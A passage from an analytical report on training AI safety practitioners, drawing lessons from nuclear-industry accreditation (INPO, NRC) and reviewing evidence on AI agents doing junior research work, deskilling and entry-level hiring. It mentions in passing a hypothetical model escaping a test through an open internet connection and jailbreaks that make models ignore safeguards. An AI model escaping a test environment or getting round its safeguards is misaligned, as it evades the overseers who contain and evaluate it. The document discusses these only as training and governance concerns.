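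The board accredits training programmes rather than individuals. Control-room operators also need a personal licence from the NRC, which runs its own exams. Maintenance workers, chemistry technicians and radiation protection staff don't need one, so for them the quality of the utility's programme matters more. The American system combines a government licence for a few critical jobs with industry accreditation of training for a wider range of jobs.

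The industry also works with community colleges on a common curriculum. A graduate with the right certificate may be able to go straight into a radiation protection job at a utility. This moves some of the cost of general training from employers to colleges and students.

### The systematic approach to training

INPO accredits programmes that follow the "systematic approach to training", a method that the NRC's staff had taken from the American military. It has five elements, which Bahadur (1993), in *Implementation of Commission Action*, sets out in the text of the federal training rule. For the fault at Three Mile Island, they might work like this:

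1. Analyse the job. Trainers list the tasks an operator must perform, including recognising a valve that has stuck open, and work out what knowledge and skill each one requires.
2. Set objectives. Given a full set of control-room readings, the operator should identify the leak within five minutes and keep the emergency pumps running.
3. Design the course and teach it, with a lesson on why the water gauge can mislead and practice in a simulator.
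4. Test each trainee against the objectives, preferably with a leak they haven't seen before.
5. Evaluate the programme and revise it. If trainees pass but crews still make the mistake, the analysis or the test has missed something.

The training rule also requires utilities to revise their programmes to reflect experience elsewhere in the industry, according to FindLaw's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*. Had such a rule existed at the time of the first incident at Davis-Besse, every owner of a similar reactor would have had to revise its training course.

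Simulators, which are full-scale copies of a plant's control room, make the testing realistic. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Nuclear Worker Training* that before 1979 many plants had none and sent operators to the manufacturer's simulator for short visits. By 2016 every plant had ready access to one, and operators routinely spent every sixth week in retraining. The NRC's catalogues for its licensing exams listed nearly 5,100 items of knowledge and ability for one of the two main reactor types and nearly 7,000 for the other. The questions had also become more practical. Candidates might once have had to define a technical term about pumps, but in a newer question they saw a pump beside a reservoir and had to say which way to move it.

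Some utilities told the NRC that job analysis was not always appropriate or sufficient, and wanted more freedom to decide what to teach shift supervisors, technical advisers and managers. These jobs depend more on judgement than following a maintenance procedure does. The NRC replied that it did not want anyone to treat the method as a cookbook, and that utilities could add anything else they thought necessary.

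The same is probably true of AI safety. The method would suit a task such as checking whether a test environment has an open internet connection, and trainers could revise the exercise after each real incident. It would help much less with teaching research taste, because nobody has a reliable list of the steps involved.

### Who was responsible for the training

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave the NRC a year to issue regulations "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training for plant staff. In February 1984, the NRC's staff proposed a regulation that would have required the systematic approach to training and let each utility work out the details.

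The industry opposed the rule. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, said that it would halt most of the accreditation work and "end the march to excellence". Others argued that utilities would stop trying to exceed the legal minimum. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed. After the industry lobbied for weak requirements on operators' experience, he wrote that it was "not yet capable of policing its members".

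The industry largely won. In March 1985 the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation in a policy statement and promised to issue no new training rules for at least two years. Zack Pate, INPO's next president, said INPO would publicly name utilities that missed the accreditation deadlines. The NRC sent observers to accreditation visits, audited training at eight utilities, and concluded in 1987 that the industry was making progress.

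Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, thought Congress had asked for more than this. Its first lawsuit failed because it came too late to challenge the policy statement and too early to challenge the NRC's answer to the group's petition for a rule. The group sued again after the NRC revised the statement in 1988.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the NRC had to make training requirements mandatory or could merely encourage utilities to adopt them (Wald, 1990). The Act let the NRC choose guidance over regulations, but it said that either one "shall establish" instructional requirements. The court held that a suggestion cannot establish a requirement, so the policy statement did not comply with the Act (ELR, *Public Citizen v. NRC*, 1990). The court did not decide whether INPO's training was good. The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's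 appeal.

The NRC's staff drafted a new rule in 1991, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it because they thought its detail might disrupt programmes that were already working. They asked for one that required the systematic approach and covered the same jobs as INPO's accreditation. Thirty people and organisations commented on the revised draft, almost all directly involved in the nuclear industry. The NRC renamed one category of staff to match INPO's name for it. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, appeared in April 1993.

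Utilities with accredited programmes hardly had to change anything, but training was now a legal duty and no longer only a promise to other utilities. The NRC still relies on INPO for most of the checking. If the accrediting board withdraws a programme's accreditation, the utility has not necessarily broken the law, because INPO's standards are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. The NRC asks the utility for an explanation, and must inspect at once if the training process has broken down or safety is at risk.

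After nine years of argument, the rule was quite close to the NRC staff's first proposal. INPO's accreditation, which Wilkinson had feared regulation would end, has continued for more than 30 years since. However, the industry had used the delay to build its programmes, and a rule written in 1984 might have been worse, because nobody yet knew what worked. A newer set of rules for licensing reactors also requires the systematic approach, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

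### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants improved greatly after 1980. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and one measure of radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level, according to the oil spill commission. The average reactor produced less than 60 per cent of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the 2000s. The country has not had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since then.

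It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. After the accident, the NRC also required better instruments and emergency procedures and stationed inspectors at the plants. Operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought many of the reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) estimated that competition and consolidation together raised reactors' performance by about 10 per cent, mainly through shorter outages. Because every utility belonged to INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

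Lochbaum's opinion of the training carries some weight because he worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised both INPO and the NRC. He thought training in 2016 was much broader and better than before the accident, and had probably helped prevent another one. But he counted six recent events that poor training had made worse. In one, a plant's owner had stopped training workers for certain refuelling tasks, and years later untrained workers failed to fit the reactor's lid properly.

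*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the fullest argument that INPO worked. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin even the best-run ones. Rees found that before 1979 each utility behaved like "an island unto itself". INPO gave them shared standards and a reason to care what other utilities thought of them.

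The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of this pressure. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including operators asleep on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. When its owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

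This shows that peers could be tough on one of their own. But INPO had complained for more than two years without getting the problem fixed, and the executives lost their positions only after the government had closed their plant. Peer pressure worked here with a regulator behind it, and would probably not have been enough alone.

Both INPO and the NRC failed at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining that was never designed to contain the high-pressure cooling water was holding it back. Staff had seen acid deposits for years, and the owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection by about six weeks.

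The campaign group Greenpeace cites Davis-Besse as evidence against INPO and also objects to INPO's secrecy. One failure among dozens of plants over two decades does not show that the system was useless, and more training might not have made employees honest. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders cannot find out whether INPO gave Davis-Besse good grades before 2002 and so cannot judge how well INPO's inspectors spot danger.

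INPO's defenders reply that plants are franker when the reports stay private. When Public Citizen's energy project sued for some of INPO's reports, INPO said it would stop giving them to the NRC if the public could read them, according to the D.C. federal district court in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential. The regulator therefore learns more than it otherwise would, but the public has to trust a body funded by the companies it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists has called this funding a possible conflict of interest.

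### How far AI companies resemble utilities

In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly. If one had an accident, its neighbours could not win its customers, and they would probably face new rules and angry voters. AI companies have some of the same worries, but they also compete for customers and staff. A company might lose business by helping a rival improve its evaluators, and might gain business if the rival had an accident, unless the accident frightened people away from AI in general.

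INPO survived the opening of electricity markets to competition, but by then it had 20 years of established practice and the backing of an insurer. It might never have started if the utilities had been competing for customers in 1979.

Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle. INPO relies on people from other utilities to inspect a plant, which works partly because the plants have similar equipment. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training systems would learn things that Anthropic badly wants to keep from OpenAI. INPO now has the same problem with start-ups that are developing competing reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that some of the start-ups could talk to it at all.

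AI companies could use neutral inspectors instead. Homewood and colleagues suggest letting reviewers read documents only in secure rooms, tracking which files they open and splitting sensitive duties between them. This would protect secrets better, but fewer engineers would learn from seeing how another company works.

The oil industry, which also has competing firms and valuable secrets, is a discouraging example. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that oil executives had more reason than those at regulated utilities to worry about antitrust law and exposing proprietary information. The companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for them.

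Another large difference is that a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence and the NRC can order it to shut, while no American law requires AI companies to hold a comparable licence. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists a shared crisis, an ultimatum on membership and peer pressure among the reasons INPO worked, and also mentions that it took on accreditation for the NRC. An AI body would have to find another way to make membership compulsory, perhaps through insurers or large customers.

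Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that self-regulation may not work without outside inspections and serious penalties. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared American members with other chemical companies and found that the members reduced their pollution more slowly. The programme had neither inspections by outsiders nor serious penalties at the time, so companies could join for the sake of their reputation and change very little.

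Finally, reactors change slowly. If 3 per cent of a catalogue of 5,000 skills went out of date each year, specialists would need to revise 150 items. If 40 per cent did, which is plausible for evaluating AI agents, they would need to revise 2,000, and instructors would need retraining too. AI companies could still adopt INPO's process of job analysis, testing and revision after incidents, but they would need a much shorter catalogue and could not wait six years between reviews.

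The 1993 rule's requirements for contractors and outside courses would fit AI companies well. A utility must make sure that contractors who work independently are qualified, and must check a supplier's course against the utility's own analysis of the job before relying on the course. A similar duty would have applied to both Anthropic and the outside firm that built its faulty test environments.

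### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its mission is to identify best practices and standards, support research and help companies share information. It works on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks, and it runs a fund for safety research. It lists no programme for training practitioners or accrediting training.

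The Frontier Model Forum most resembles INPO in its work on sharing information. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement that lets companies tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in advanced models, according to its *Progress Update*. Its *FMF Information Sharing* also lists a May 2026 paper on reporting and responding to incidents. In December 2026 the forum was inviting public comments on a framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

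This could provide training material. If a company reported that a model had escaped from a test through an open connection, the others could add the case to their evaluators' exercises within days. INPO goes further by telling plants what to do about a reported event and writing up any serious gaps its inspectors find.

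## Whether AI systems remove the work on which beginners learn

Apprenticeship depends on tasks that are simple enough for a beginner but still useful to the master. The Liberian tailors' apprentices, for instance, saved their masters time by hemming garments. Beginners in AI safety have had similar work, such as rerunning an experiment with one setting changed, watching a training run for errors, or reading hundreds of logs. If AI systems do these tasks, employers have less reason to take on beginners, who would also have fewer ways to learn.

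The Swiss apprenticeship survey suggests that a small drop in the value of apprentices' work might be enough to deter employers from training them. The average firm gains only about 4,500 francs a year from each apprentice, and that gain would disappear if AI reduced the value of the apprentice's work by 14 per cent. If AI halved that value, each apprentice would cost the firm about 11,700 francs a year.

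AI can also make beginners more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with the largest gains among the least experienced. So AI's effect on beginners depends largely on whether it helps them with a task or does it for them.

### How much research work AI agents already do

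According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the company's agents now complete without help an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent by October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over to them.

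The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching runs and 25 per cent of those for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis tasks.

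Monitoring a training run is a typical beginner's task. It is dull, and usually nothing goes wrong, but someone who does it for a few weeks learns what a healthy run looks like. A busy researcher also has less reason to give this task to a person than any other on this list.

Even a 46 per cent success rate is enough to change who gets the work. If a task would take a beginner three hours and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check an agent's attempt, trying the agent first saves an average of about 83 minutes of the beginner's time for 20 minutes of the researcher's. The researcher will therefore usually try the agent first and give the beginner the tasks at which it failed, which will tend to be harder than the ones beginners used to start with.

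In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This closely resembles the work many fellows do. The agents still needed steering. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

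Beginners may also be losing contact with experienced colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers presumably got answers faster from an AI agent, but at office hours a newcomer could also have heard how an expert found the fault in someone else's experiment.

Agents have done less well on open-ended questions. In July 2026, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in computing and six days. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and they did not change course after bad reviews.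 The test was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

Researchers at OpenAI report that people still supply most of the ideas there. Those who work on safety monitoring told the company that a person had come up with every idea they named as contributing to its two latest models. For the newer model, some researchers who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

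### Experiments on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers spent up to 35 minutes on two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had made and fixed more errors during the tasks.

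Shen and Tamkin describe the gap between the groups as 17 per cent, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 per cent. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so the trial shows how competent people learn a new tool, not how novices learn to program.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

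| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
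| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People chose their own approach, so the table can't prove that asking questions caused the higher scores. More curious programmers may both ask more questions and remember more. But those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything, so learning need not take much extra time.

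A larger trial, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI assistance among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned classes to practise mathematics with their notes alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that had teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with notes alone, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only notes. Pupils who had received hints did about as well as the notes group, despite their much higher scores in practice.

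AI can also teach better than a good class. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class, with group work and feedback from an instructor, and another at home with an AI tutor, varying the order between groups. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions in advance and told it to reveal one step at a time. The tests came straight after the lessons and covered introductory physics, so the result may not carry over to research, where the solutions aren't known in advance.

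In all three trials, people learned more when they had to do some of the thinking. A tool that waits for the learner to try first, explains, or gives a hint leaves the learner something to work out. How well people perform with the AI is a poor guide to how much they have learned, as the Turkish pupils' practice scores show, so a mentor needs to see the learner work without it.

### Whether experts lose skills

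Experienced people may also lose skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors in the study had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

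The study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The patients differed somewhat between the periods, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the fall as an early signal rather than an established effect.

A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used such software. The seven less experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before using the software, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before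 and after figures were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed.

So the software seems to have helped the less experienced doctors without teaching them anything lasting. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the results are compatible with a final rate from about 27 to 39 per cent, a range that includes both a real loss and a real gain.

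### The competence shadow

The experiments above measure what people can do after using AI. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) examines how AI affects a safety analysis while an engineer is working on it. His running example is a robot that helps elderly people at home. An engineer has to list what could go wrong with it, and nobody can check that the list is complete until accidents happen.

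Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts:

- domain knowledge, such as how the robot's arm works and how it can fail;
- knowledge of safety standards and approval procedures;
- operational experience of how systems fail in practice;
- an understanding of context, since a sudden arm movement is a minor problem in a supervised factory but could badly hurt a confused patient at home;
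- judgement of how likely and how serious a risk is, which comes from comparing predictions with what happened.

Siddique thinks AI is strongest on standards and documents and weakest on the last three parts. An engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards can pick up those weaknesses. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four ways it happens. The list suggests what sort of hazard to look for. Checking it takes time the engineer could spend looking for others. An engineer who thinks of something the AI left out may doubt it and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

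He puts these effects into a formula for the share of hazards that the engineer and the AI find together:

Q = A + (1 − A) × f × e × r × t × H

A is the share of hazards the AI finds, and H is the share the engineer would find alone. Each of the other four terms is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after one of the effects. Siddique sets A at 0.65, H at 0.85, and the four fractions at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The result is 0.68, so an engineer who would have found 85 per cent of the hazards alone finds 68 per cent with the AI's help.

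The 68 per cent follows correctly from the formula, but Siddique did not measure any of the numbers that go into it, as he acknowledges. The formula also multiplies four effects that may overlap. An engineer who has stopped looking for a kind of hazard will spend less time exploring, for example, and multiplying would then count some of the harm twice. The general worry is better supported than the 68 per cent figure. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

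Some of the paper's comparisons need correcting. It says that starting from the AI's list does no harm if the AI finds at least 74 per cent of the hazards, but the formula gives a threshold of about 84 per cent. It also compares the 68 per cent, which assumes one engineer, with 88 per cent for three engineers and an AI who work separately and then combine their lists. With three engineers in both cases, the figures are 73 and 88 per cent, so working separately still looks better, but by less.

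Siddique's highest figure, 90 per cent, is for an engineer who lists the hazards first and then asks the AI what is missing. In his formula for this case, the AI can only add hazards, so the result can never be worse than the engineer alone. The high score is therefore more an assumption than a finding, though the method is still sensible and easy to try.

The original formula has an implication for beginners that Siddique does not discuss. Suppose a beginner would find 40 per cent of the hazards alone. Starting from the AI's list, she hands in 66 per cent, but the AI found 65 of those 66 points, and she has had little practice at finding the hazards it missed. This way of working makes an expert's analysis worse, but because it makes a beginner's look much better, neither she nor her manager has an obvious reason to stop.

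### Entry-level jobs

Researchers disagree about whether employers are already hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year.

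Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in data on about 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for people to bring AI into their work later employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, rather than dismissing more.

Critics point out that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, American interest rates had been rising for eight months and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were already cutting back. A firm that had hired too many programmers might well stop recruiting graduates first, with or without AI. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in America was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect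 of chatbots on pay or hours.

The Danish and Yale results contradict the American payroll data less than they seem to, because an average across many workers can hide a fall in employment among a small group of young ones. The payroll data are fairly good evidence that employment fell among young people in exposed jobs, and weaker evidence that AI caused most of the fall. All four studies end in 2025, before agents could do most of what OpenAI now reports they can do.

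In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater". The headline goes further than his statement, and Anthropic still runs a fellowship for people new to the field.

### Protecting practice and testing judgement

One conclusion is that AI safety training must include work without AI, because people will otherwise be unable to supervise it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check the AI's code. One had stopped learning how new tools worked and just asked the AI. Others were unconcerned, and a senior engineer was sorry that juniors asked fewer questions but said they now learned faster.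 MATS Research's interviewees thought that senior engineers used AI tools far better than juniors did, and that juniors often accepted bad code.

Some Anthropic engineers occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know the AI could do it. A fellowship could make this a rule. If fellows worked without AI one day in five and got half as much done on that day, they would lose a tenth of their output. That loss seems reasonable, but an employer may not want to accept it to build skills that a fellow can take to a rival.

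Fellows could also use Siddique's safer way of working as an exercise. Before opening an AI's draft plan for an evaluation, they would list what could go wrong with it, then compare their list with the AI's and the mentor's. The mentor would learn what each fellow had missed, which would not be visible in a polished joint document.

Telling people that AI makes mistakes is probably not enough to teach them when to rely on it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had taken a course in AI literacy. In another trial, doctors gained little from a model that was usually right. Those with access to it scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 92.

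A test of judgement should therefore penalise both accepting flawed work and rejecting good work. An examiner could give candidates 20 evaluation reports written by AI, 8 of them with a serious flaw. A candidate who rejects every report catches all 8 flaws but also rejects the 12 good reports. One who catches 6 flaws and wrongly rejects 2 good reports is much more useful. Someone would have to supervise the test, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot after explicit warnings.

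### Training fewer people for execution

The opposite conclusion is that the field should stop training large numbers of people to run other people's experiments. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. MATS Research added in a comment that the AI companies still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected AI to replace most of those skills within a few years.

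An internal poll at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They didn't have to act on their answers, but the margin is very large, and a beginner would presumably have done worse than the mid-career engineer.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who joins MATS in January 2027 and stays for 15 months will finish in April 2028, a month after that target. If OpenAI succeeds, mentors' time would be better used on a few people who can already choose good questions, or on roles where a person has to persuade a legislator or take responsibility for an audit.

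However, OpenAI's safety work has so far needed more people. The documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other teams. Most of the growth came after agents began doing much of the routine work, and it sped up after a serious incident in July.

Cutting the intake would also reduce the supply of future mentors. In the earlier example of mentor growth, where 5 per cent of mentors leave each year, taking one fellow a year instead of two would cut growth from about 11 per cent to about 4 per cent. The number of mentors would then take 17 years to double. That would not matter if AI could soon do the mentors' work too, but if it could not, the field would find it hard to recover.

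Much depends on whether people can learn to judge experiments without running many themselves, which nobody has tested in AI safety. A programme could test it by having some fellows run their own experiments for three months while others direct agents, then asking both groups to find faults planted in work they had not seen. If those who directed agents did just as well, there would be little reason to keep teaching fellows to run experiments themselves. If they did worse, fellows should keep running some experiments themselves even when an agent would be faster.
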